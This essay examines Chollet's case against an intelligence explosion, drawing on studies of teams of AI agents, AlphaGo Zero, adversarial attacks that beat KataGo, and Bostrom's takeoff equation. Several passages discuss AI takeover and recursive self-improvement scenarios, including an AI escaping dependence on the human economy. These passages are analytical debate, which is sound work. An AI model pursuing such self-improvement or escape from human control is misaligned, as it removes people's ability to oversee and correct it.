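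Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in teams of AI agents and recommends restricting which agents communicate with each other.

Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends largely on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, a team whose agents worked separately did 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the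 time.

Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each agent in a team had less computing power. An AI company with rapidly growing effective compute could add agents without taking any from the others. But extra spending doesn't guarantee better results. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six multi-agent systems built on GPT-4.1, an older model, and at most one beat a single agent. The other five scored between 2.56 and 11.29 percentage points lower than the single agent and were less cost-effective.

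More recent results are better for proponents. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues let agents working on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, share their work through a common folder. A team of agents succeeded as often as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Once one agent had made a breakthrough, the rest could build on it.

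Park and colleagues also gave agents a small problem in AI research: shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. The best of four agents working separately got it down to 3,160 bytes, while the best human solution was 2,461. Four agents that communicated reached 1,957 bytes, with 99.4 percent accuracy. They caution that separate agents may do better when computing power is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress. File size is a clear measure, but the value of a new research idea may take months to judge.

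Anthropic has run the largest of these tests. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents running the company's model, Claude, took 11 days to turn the theorem's proof into code that a computer could check. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents then repeated the work in 28.7 hours. The new team was at least ten times larger and finished in about a ninth of the time.

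The gain can't all be credited to the larger team's size, because that team also used a newer model and started with 47 smaller results that the original team had proved. Even so, it used only a third as much text as the original team, so its size evidently didn't overwhelm it with messages. One agent led and 999 helped, and they claimed tasks through a shared database rather than all talking to one another.

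Early attempts at the original project failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. This is a useful correction to Bostrom's idea of the copy clan, because the agents were copies of the same model with the same goal and still needed someone to design a system for dividing the work.

Teams of AI agents can also build ordinary software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can follow. The project cost $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux operating system.

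Both projects divide neatly into parts that a computer can check. The Fermat team also knew roughly what steps to take, because it had a list of 60 statements to prove and a proof that mathematicians had accepted decades earlier. Finding a new approach may be much harder to divide among many agents. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026), and reaching a result that was known in advance cannot prove him wrong.

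### The parts that stay slow

Copying seriously weakens Chollet's comparison of one artificial mind with a whole civilisation. If a developer can run a million copies of an AI, those copies form a large workforce, and its strength depends on how well they cooperate. Experiments so far suggest that they can cooperate well on work that is easy to divide and check, but often cooperate badly on other work.

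Chollet also argued that a lack of opportunities holds gifted people back. Yudkowsky wonders whether this means opportunities have to come in order, with each technology making the next one possible. If they do, he asks, why couldn't a more powerful intelligence go through the sequence much faster?

Speed and copying could probably accelerate mathematics, because every step consists of thinking. In medicine, a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many copies of a brilliant doctor there are. The copies could run more trials at once, but they would have to wait for one trial to end before using its results to design the next. AI research lies somewhere between the two, since it also involves waiting for training runs. A three-month run would seem to last 250 years to a mind that thought 1,000 times faster than ours.

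Genewein and colleagues mention Marcus Hutter's idea that if minds lived in a virtual world that kept speeding up, the only change they noticed might be the physical world outside slowing to a crawl. Anything they still needed from it, such as new chips or more electricity, would take longer and longer to arrive by their own clocks.

Chollet's comparison with a factory therefore still partly holds. Speed and copying would accelerate every step that consists of thinking, but the other steps would keep their old pace. Yudkowsky guesses that these slower steps would limit researchers who think 1,000 times faster to 50 times the present rate of progress. For Chollet to be right about the pace of AI, the slower steps would have to keep those researchers close to the present rate.

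## Must a machine depend on human culture as people do?

Even a million copies of a fast mind would still need knowledge. People get most of theirs from a culture, and Chollet expects machines to do the same. He is probably right about people, as Henrich's examples of starving explorers suggest. Proponents reply that people depend on culture because of how they evolved, and that a mind with a different origin may not need it.

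### Children raised without people

Chollet's evidence is that feral children, who grow up without human contact, become "effectively animals" and can't pick up language or human behaviour later. The known cases are few and hard to interpret. In 1970, social workers in California found a 13-year-old girl, later known as Genie, who had spent most of her life locked in a room. She learned many words but never normal grammar. Her father had also beaten her and fed her badly, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from isolation.

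Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's reply to Chollet that if isolation alone does cause such damage, evolution would lead us to expect it. If something is always present while a species evolves, the species' genes can come to rely on it. The visual cortex relies on light in this way, but light doesn't teach it how to see. Yudkowsky says that if the cortex were a blank slate that took everything from its surroundings, it should be able to run an octopus's eyes as easily as human ones.

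A missing input can ruin a system even when most of what the system does comes from other sources. A petrol car won't run without spark plugs, but they are a tiny part of the car. Human children have always grown up among other people, so the human brain could safely evolve to depend on their company for part of its development. Cases of feral children show that this company is necessary, but not how much of a normal adult's intelligence comes from it, or whether a designer could build the missing part into a machine.

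From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no sign language in common. Ann Senghas and other researchers have documented how the children created one, and how younger pupils made it more systematic as they joined. The children needed one another, but nobody had to give them a finished language. Yudkowsky similarly argues that human civilisation as a whole must have taught itself, because "we didn't learn from aliens".

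But civilisation needed a great many people and thousands of years to do so. To answer Chollet, Yudkowsky needed an example of a machine that had done the same kind of thing alone and quickly, and a Go-playing program had just done it.

### Three days of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Players learn from teachers, proverbs and a huge collection of recorded games.

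AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, also started from human games. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, did not. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves:

1. A neural network looks at the board and makes two guesses, one about which moves are promising and one about who will win.
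2. A search uses those guesses to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and picks a move. Because it looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred and to the actual result.
4. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

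AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised chips to its opponent's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

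Silver and colleagues also tested whether human knowledge would have helped. They trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", simple chains of captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

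This is strong evidence that a machine can do without a culture that people need, but it doesn't show that the machine learned from less experience. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take a person playing five a day about 2,700 years. Silver and colleagues describe human knowledge of Go as the product of millions of games over thousands of years, so AlphaGo Zero went through something like a whole culture's worth of practice in far less time.

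Human culture also contributed a good deal to the program before it played its first game. Its designers gave it the rules, a precise method of scoring, a network shaped to fit the grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. The network's design came from research on image recognition. Chollet could fairly say that the program replaced the culture of Go players but relied on the culture of machine learning researchers. An AI that improved itself without people would have to replace the researchers' culture too.

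### What Go has that most problems lack

Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the broader problems that people solve. He asks why, if a program can surpass all human knowledge of Go, an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass human understanding of how to reason or do science.

One reason is that Go is unusually easy to practise. Its rules are fixed and fully known, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Every finished game has a clear winner. Practice is also fast, since a game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds a move. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can see everything.

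Few important problems have all these features. A computer can't yet simulate a patient well enough to replace a drug trial, and a government can't replay a decade to see whether a different policy would have worked better. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to Go, since a computer can run the code or check the proof. The argument from AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong for some kinds of thinking and weak for others. Whether it applies to AI research depends largely on how easily an AI can find out that one of its ideas has failed.

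### A trick that beginners can see through

Later research on Go found a weakness in programs that teach themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs.

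The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. The trick worked in 72 percent of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before every move. People can use it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) notes that Lee Sedol had called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated".

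KataGo's developer began to include such positions in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this and two other defences worked:

| Defence | How a new attacker did |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring trick | Won 56 percent of games against KataGo's version of May 2024 |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | Won 81 percent, after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power |
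| A different kind of neural network | Also won with the ring trick |

The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plainer account, reports that one attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but only 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. The 56 percent in the table is harder to dismiss, because in those games KataGo was searching about a thousand times as much as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

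Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so they don't exploit its mistakes. This supports Chollet, because a human community contains people who play in odd ways, and a mind that learns alone misses what they would have taught it. But the variety doesn't have to come from people, since a program found the ring trick and a developer can train many different attacking programs.

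The weakness is also a reason for caution about "AGI Zero". Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excelling at one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability. If about a year and a half of patching didn't fix one fault in a game with complete rules, people should expect faults that are harder to find in a system that taught itself science.

### Two stones ahead

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He played with a two-stone handicap in his favour, as 이 (2026) reports in the Korean sports daily Ilgan Sports (*'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*). Despite this advantage, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats the win as an encouraging sign of what people can do.

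The head start was worth about 17 points, according to a Guangzhou newspaper's account of the second game, *韓国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game. He won the second game by 4.5 points, mostly by keeping the position simple and avoiding fights. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Both margins were smaller than the head start, so the match gives no reason to think he would win on equal terms.

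The match does suggest that the gap between the best person and the best free program is fairly small. Go players used to say that a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones against God. If that is roughly right, thousands of years of human culture had brought people quite close to perfect play, as Chollet's picture of a nearly round ball would predict. But AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without drawing on that culture. So a machine can do without human traditions even on a problem where people have little room left to improve.

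### Language models as cultural technology

Language models learn in almost the opposite way to AlphaGo Zero. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models' knowledge depends entirely on it. Both sides can therefore cite them as evidence.

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents in the making. A market price, for instance, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody expects it to become more intelligent than the traders. On this view, a language model is a powerful new way to reorganise what people have already written, and it depends on people to keep adding new material.

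Proponents emphasise how quickly the models absorbed that stock of knowledge. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 why a superhuman AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and developers now put much of the public internet into a model in a single training run. A person needs about twenty years to absorb a small part of one culture. If knowledge is mostly external, as Chollet holds, much of it is available to any system that can read. Bostrom had already listed such ready-made content as a possible cause of rapid gains.

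Both sides agree that the models came from culture, but they disagree about whether this origin limits them. Students also depend on textbooks, yet some later correct them, which a library never does. The comparison with print and markets would fail if a model could regularly produce new knowledge, check it and learn from the result. It would hold if models could only recombine what people had written, because progress would still depend on people.

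Some knowledge is never written down. A nurse may know which doctor to call at night, and a technician may know that a certain machine runs hot. A model can't learn such things by reading. It would have to learn them on the job, as a new employee does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew a broader conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to learn how to use an invention before it changes much. They also argue that biology never fixed human ability, since people have always extended it with tools. AI would then be one more such tool, and "superintelligence" would be a misleading name for it.

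*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. A reply by the same team, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), points out that many doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots very quickly, without waiting for their institutions to adapt. It also finds no good reason to think that people with tools are near the limit of what any mind could do.

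The evidence on adoption helps proponents less than it may seem to, because a doctor can consult a chatbot within a day without the hospital having reorganised itself around one. Their second point matters more, since a tool that could do its user's whole job would no longer be much like electricity. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed, mostly about when, or whether, such systems would arrive.

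### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

In November 2026 a language model helped to produce a proof that no library contained. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

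Existing mathematics, Alpöge and Claude each deserve some of the credit for the proof. The problem, the theory around it and the language in which to check an answer all came from existing mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude did more and more of the work as the proof took shape. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

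All of them may have been necessary, but existing mathematics can't explain why the proof came in 2026. Every number theorist had access to the same published work, and many had spent years on the problem. The new factor was the AI, or the AI together with someone who knew how to direct it. Farrell and colleagues could still call Claude a cultural technology, but it would be one that helped add something the culture had not produced by itself.

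Alpöge's share is harder to estimate. Choosing an approach may take only a few sentences and still decide whether the other 17 million lines of the proof are worth writing. We would learn more if someone gave the same model another famous problem with no guidance, or gave a dozen other mathematicians the same model. A stricter test would copy AlphaGo Zero and train a model on no human mathematics beyond a set of axioms. Until someone does that, the proof shows only that a machine can go beyond human culture after absorbing it. AlphaGo Zero did more, because it learned without human games, but mathematics is a far richer subject than Go.

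Mathematics also shares Go's main advantage, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. The result is therefore weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

### Kasparov against the World

Chollet's other argument about culture is that civilisation as a whole builds AI, not any individual, so no single AI will build a better one either.

Yudkowsky looks for the general rule behind this inference, which seems to be that if civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. The rule doesn't hold for all problems, since the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after centuries of human effort at chess. Chollet would need a narrower rule that covers building AI but not chess, and a reason to believe it. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection didn't adapt human brains for designing AI, so an AI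 specialised in programming might have a large advantage.

Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's win over the World, a team of thousands of players who chose their moves by vote. He infers that one slightly better brain can beat thousands of others combined, so an AI could outdo a civilisation without matching its total computing power.

The game is weaker evidence than that. A vote is a poor way to combine what people know, because a brilliant idea counts for no more than a bad one. Civilisation usually divides work among specialists instead, each of whom handles a small part of making something like a computer chip. Kasparov had also learned from chess culture. He had grown up with coaches and a vast literature of openings, and he could read the World's discussions on a public forum. His win shows that a crowd can waste most of its ability. AlphaGo Zero is a much better example of a mind that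 beats a culture without having learned from it.

### Engelbart's mouse

The economist Robin Hanson had already offered a candidate for Chollet's narrower rule in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

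He thought that the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared text editing, years before almost anyone else had them. If a small group could pull away from the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one should have. But its tools didn't make it dramatically better at building tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

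Hanson doubts that a few missing insights explain the failure, or that a glimpse of modern software would have rescued the team. He argues that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If useful knowledge is this scattered, one brilliant mind can't get ahead of everyone else by thinking harder, because most of what it needs comes from other people's experience. This gives Chollet a reason to treat chess differently from AI, since a chess player doesn't need feedback from a large number of users to find out which moves are bad.

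Yudkowsky answered that the important difference is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He called this "recursivity" and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse made it easier to edit a document, but the people inventing the next tool had the same brains as before. An AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement.

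That is a real difference, but it doesn't remove the need for small insights. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can design proteins to order and so build its own biology and machinery. It would then hardly need the human economy, but by that point it has already solved the problem Hanson raises. The example doesn't explain how the AI learned which of its designs work outside a computer.

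Hanson's argument is strongest against the prediction of a single winner. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread to many groups, while one early form of life seems to have eliminated every other. He accepted that growth can speed up sharply, and by his count up to three bursts of mutual improvement in tools had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An intelligence explosion across a whole industry, with thousands of firms copying one another, could be another such burst.

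How quickly users find a tool's faults also depends on who they are. AI agents already use coding tools, so a company could have a million copies of an AI build such tools, use them and report every small problem to one another within the hour. But nurses and patients use hospital software, and they would find its faults no faster than they do now.

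## What does Bostrom's equation show?

Chollet's steady pace depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Bostrom relates these two quantities in an equation in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014, three years before Chollet's essay, so it isn't a reply to him, but the equation lets us work out what would have to be true for him to be right.

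### Effort divided by difficulty

The equation is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort needed for each further gain in intelligence. If a team puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence costs 20 units, the system gains 5 points a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise that to 10.

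Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, points out in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, that the equation is true by definition. Recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress, so no observation could refute the equation. We can use it to make predictions only if we add assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

Bostrom divides the effort to improve a system's intelligence into work by the system itself, work by the project building it, and useful work by the rest of the world. At first the system contributes very little. After the crossover point, it contributes more than everyone else combined, so any gain in its intelligence adds substantially to that effort.

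Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save about 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. Like Engelbart's team, Google would have to supply almost everything its employees use to think and work before a 10 percent improvement in its products made them nearly 10 percent more productive.

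Crossover is also relevant to Hanson's doubt that one project could get far ahead of the others. Bostrom imagines an AI that takes nine months to go from human level to crossover, then three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would have a strongly superintelligent AI three months before its nearest rival reached crossover.

### Three paths from crossover

Suppose an AI reaches crossover with an intelligence of 1, and time is measured in years. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI then supplies all the effort and that its effort equals its intelligence (O = I). How its intelligence changes from there depends only on recalcitrance.

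If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows at a rate equal to its current level. This growth is exponential, and intelligence reaches about 20 after three years.

If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence (R = I), an AI that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, but each further point of intelligence takes twice as much effort to gain. The two changes cancel out, so intelligence rises by a steady 1 point a year and reaches 4 after three years.

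If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I), the AI puts in more effort as it improves, and each further point of intelligence takes less effort. Intelligence is then 1/(1 − t), where t is in years. It reaches 2 after six months, 12 after eleven months and 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the first year, and it grows without bound as the year ends.

| Recalcitrance | Growth rate | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
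|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (R = 1) | I | 1.6 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Rising (R = I) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Falling (R = 1/I) | I² | 2 | no finite value | – |

Chollet's account of science matches the row with rising recalcitrance. Effort keeps growing, but discoveries get harder at the same rate, so progress stays steady. He could therefore accept Bostrom's equation, and even that an AI past crossover would do most of the work of improving itself. The dispute is over how recalcitrance changes. Chollet could add that civilisation hasn't exploded, even though it is long past crossover, since all the effort to improve it comes from inside.

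The record of civilisation doesn't clearly support a straight line, though. Grace mentions that the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year, despite enormous effort. Growth of 2 percent a year is slow but still exponential, and in the equation it corresponds to a constant recalcitrance of 50 instead of 1. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at that rate. An explosion therefore requires recalcitrance to be low and not to rise too fast.

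Straight-line growth also requires recalcitrance to rise in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance rose as the square root of intelligence, the AI's intelligence would reach 36 after ten years, compared with 11 on the straight line. If it rose as the square of intelligence, the AI would reach only 4.6.

Chollet's other prediction, an S-curve, is compatible with an explosion. Suppose intelligence has a ceiling of 1,000 and recalcitrance rises only as the AI approaches that ceiling, from about 1 at the start to 2 at the halfway mark. Growth is then almost exponential for several years, and the AI reaches 500 in just under seven years.

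### Bostrom's own example

Bostrom also works through a case with constant recalcitrance, but his more dramatic example starts before crossover. People put in roughly constant effort, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, about the historical pace of Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) combined with better software. For constant effort to keep doubling capacity at this pace, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. Bostrom assumes that it keeps falling this way after crossover, and adds the AI's effort to the people's. In this model, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months.

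Changing only what recalcitrance does after crossover, and keeping his other assumptions, gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance after crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to capacity | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doublings are only eight months apart, so people watching an AI just after crossover would struggle to tell which path it was on. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the curve.

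Bostrom presents the example only as an illustration. He concludes that AI is more likely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years than over decades, though he doesn't rule out a slower transition.

Thorstad warns that a curve can fit the past closely and still fail to predict the future. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and about eight billion people were alive in 2026. The model correctly described a feedback loop, with more people leading to faster growth, but its authors had no good reason to extend it so far.

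### Are there easy gains waiting?

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. One is a hardware overhang, meaning that when someone first writes human-level software, the world may already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies at high speed. If the first such program ran on a single PC, its owners could scale it up thousands of times for a million dollars.

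Bostrom also describes a content overhang, a stock of existing knowledge that an AI could absorb once able to understand it. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and masters everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

Grace doubts that these overhangs would still exist by the time AI reached human level. She asks why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. If hardware was cheap and useful, developers would probably have bought plenty of it by then. One participant in the reading group replies that an AI below some threshold might not be able to read at all, but concedes that someone would then have to explain why the ability appears so suddenly.

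Grace was right about content, since developers gave language models much of the public internet long before the models could do a researcher's job. Thorstad similarly objects that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's collective knowledge and has helped us only to a limited extent. No person has read more than a tiny part of it, which weakens this objection. Still, early language models had read far more than any person and were worse than people at most work, so reading alone isn't enough to match human ability.

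Grace was only partly right about hardware, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose training a human-level model takes 10²⁹ operations over three months, in line with Forethought's earlier guess, and running it takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. If memory were no obstacle, the computers that trained the model could then run about 13 million copies of it. The training method creates this overhang, even if developers haven't overlooked cheap hardware. But Grace is still right that an overhang is a one-off gain, because once those copies are running, more copies need more chips.

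Bostrom also suggests that programmers might be missing only one insight, and that finding it once everything else was in place could take an AI from below human level to far above it. Thorstad replies that this merely restates the hope behind the intelligence explosion, because Bostrom offers no evidence that such an insight exists. Grace adds that large fields rarely jump ahead because of one insight, and that anyone could make the same suggestion about any technology.

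Gradual progress can also look like a jump. Bostrom describes an AI that combines specialised problem-solving methods with general reasoning and uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised methods always score 50, while general reasoning starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. The AI's score stays at 50 for four months, then rises by 10 points every month. Grace objects that the example shows how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to expect low recalcitrance. It is still a useful warning against taking flat test scores as evidence that progress is hard.

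### Will the effort keep growing?

Grace thinks that without the overhangs, the case for a fast takeoff depends on a huge increase in optimization power. Bostrom expects people to supply the first part of the increase, because a promising AI would attract researchers and money, especially if its success surprised the world. After crossover, the AI would supply most of the rest. He argues that this growth in effort could produce a fast takeoff even if recalcitrance rose moderately.

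Grace replies that many projects attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world. She also looked at whether a burst of funding speeds up a technology. Rich countries greatly increased funding for renewable energy in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet the measures of progress she examined responded surprisingly little. She looked at only one technology, and not very closely, but the result is a reason to doubt that more funding quickly produces progress.

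Spending on AI hardware has grown rapidly, as Bostrom expected. But it can't keep growing at that pace for long, so the equation gives sustained explosive growth only if the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement before investment slows. Grace complains that Bostrom never estimates how much effort this would require or where the crossover lies, and that without such estimates his argument doesn't distinguish AI from other popular technologies.

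### What a perfect reasoner would still need

Among the replies to Bostrom, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) comes closest to Chollet's argument. Benthall treats intelligence as the ability to make good predictions and asks how an AI could improve that ability by changing itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. The only intelligent way for it to revise its starting assumptions is to learn from evidence. To improve further, it needs better data or more hardware, and how easily it can get them depends on its surroundings.

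The coin predictors show how much data a precise estimate can require. After 100 flips of a roughly fair coin, even a perfect reasoner knows the chance of heads only to within about 10 percentage points. Narrowing this to 1 point takes about 10,000 flips. Each tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as much data, and thinking harder about the first 100 flips doesn't help.

Benthall shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly instead of explosively, as in Chollet's account. Contrary to Benthall's claim, Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance. He allows for a slight rise around the human level and expects a steeper one as a system approaches physical limits.

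Commenters in the forum discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* raise a stronger objection, that Benthall doesn't show self-improvement would stop near the human level. Yudkowsky objects to "bounded, therefore harmless" in much the same way. To prevent an explosion, recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and Benthall gives little evidence that it does. One commenter adds that reasoning mostly consists of finding good approximations with limited data and memory. People differ greatly in this skill, and an AI could get much better at it before it came near perfect prediction.

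The same commenter thinks an AI with internet access would have plenty of data, because it could process only a small fraction of it. Grace's objection now applies here too, since developers have already used so much of the internet for training. An AI doing AI research would need new data from experiments, so getting data would depend partly on having the computing power to run them. Benthall himself writes that his is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

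### Did Moore's law get easier?

Thorstad's most specific charge is that Bostrom misreads Moore's law. Bostrom's example of unbounded growth depends on recalcitrance falling, and he infers this fall by assuming that capacity doubled under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

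This correction is right, but it doesn't alone show that recalcitrance was rising. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over that period, it grew about three-million-fold. With eighteen times the effort, researchers in 2014 were adding transistors about three million times as fast as in 1971, so each unit of effort added about 165,000 times as many as in 1971. If we measure intelligence by counting transistors, recalcitrance fell by the same factor, though this is less than Bostrom assumed.

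Thorstad's other objection matters more. He denies that computers became millions of times more intelligent as their chips gained millions of times more transistors, and points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess ratings. If each doubling of transistors adds one point of intelligence, then intelligence rose by a steady half a point a year while the effort behind it grew eighteen-fold, which means recalcitrance also rose eighteen-fold. Whether recalcitrance fell or rose over this period therefore depends on how we measure intelligence.

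Thorstad concludes that Bostrom describes how an explosion might happen without showing that it is likely. That is a fair assessment of Bostrom's chapter alone. In *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. Thorstad argues against sustained growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but years of AI progress could happen in months without making machines nearly that intelligent.

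### A quantity without a unit

Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also faults him for lacking a single, consistent concept of intelligence. This is a serious problem for the equation because changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential.

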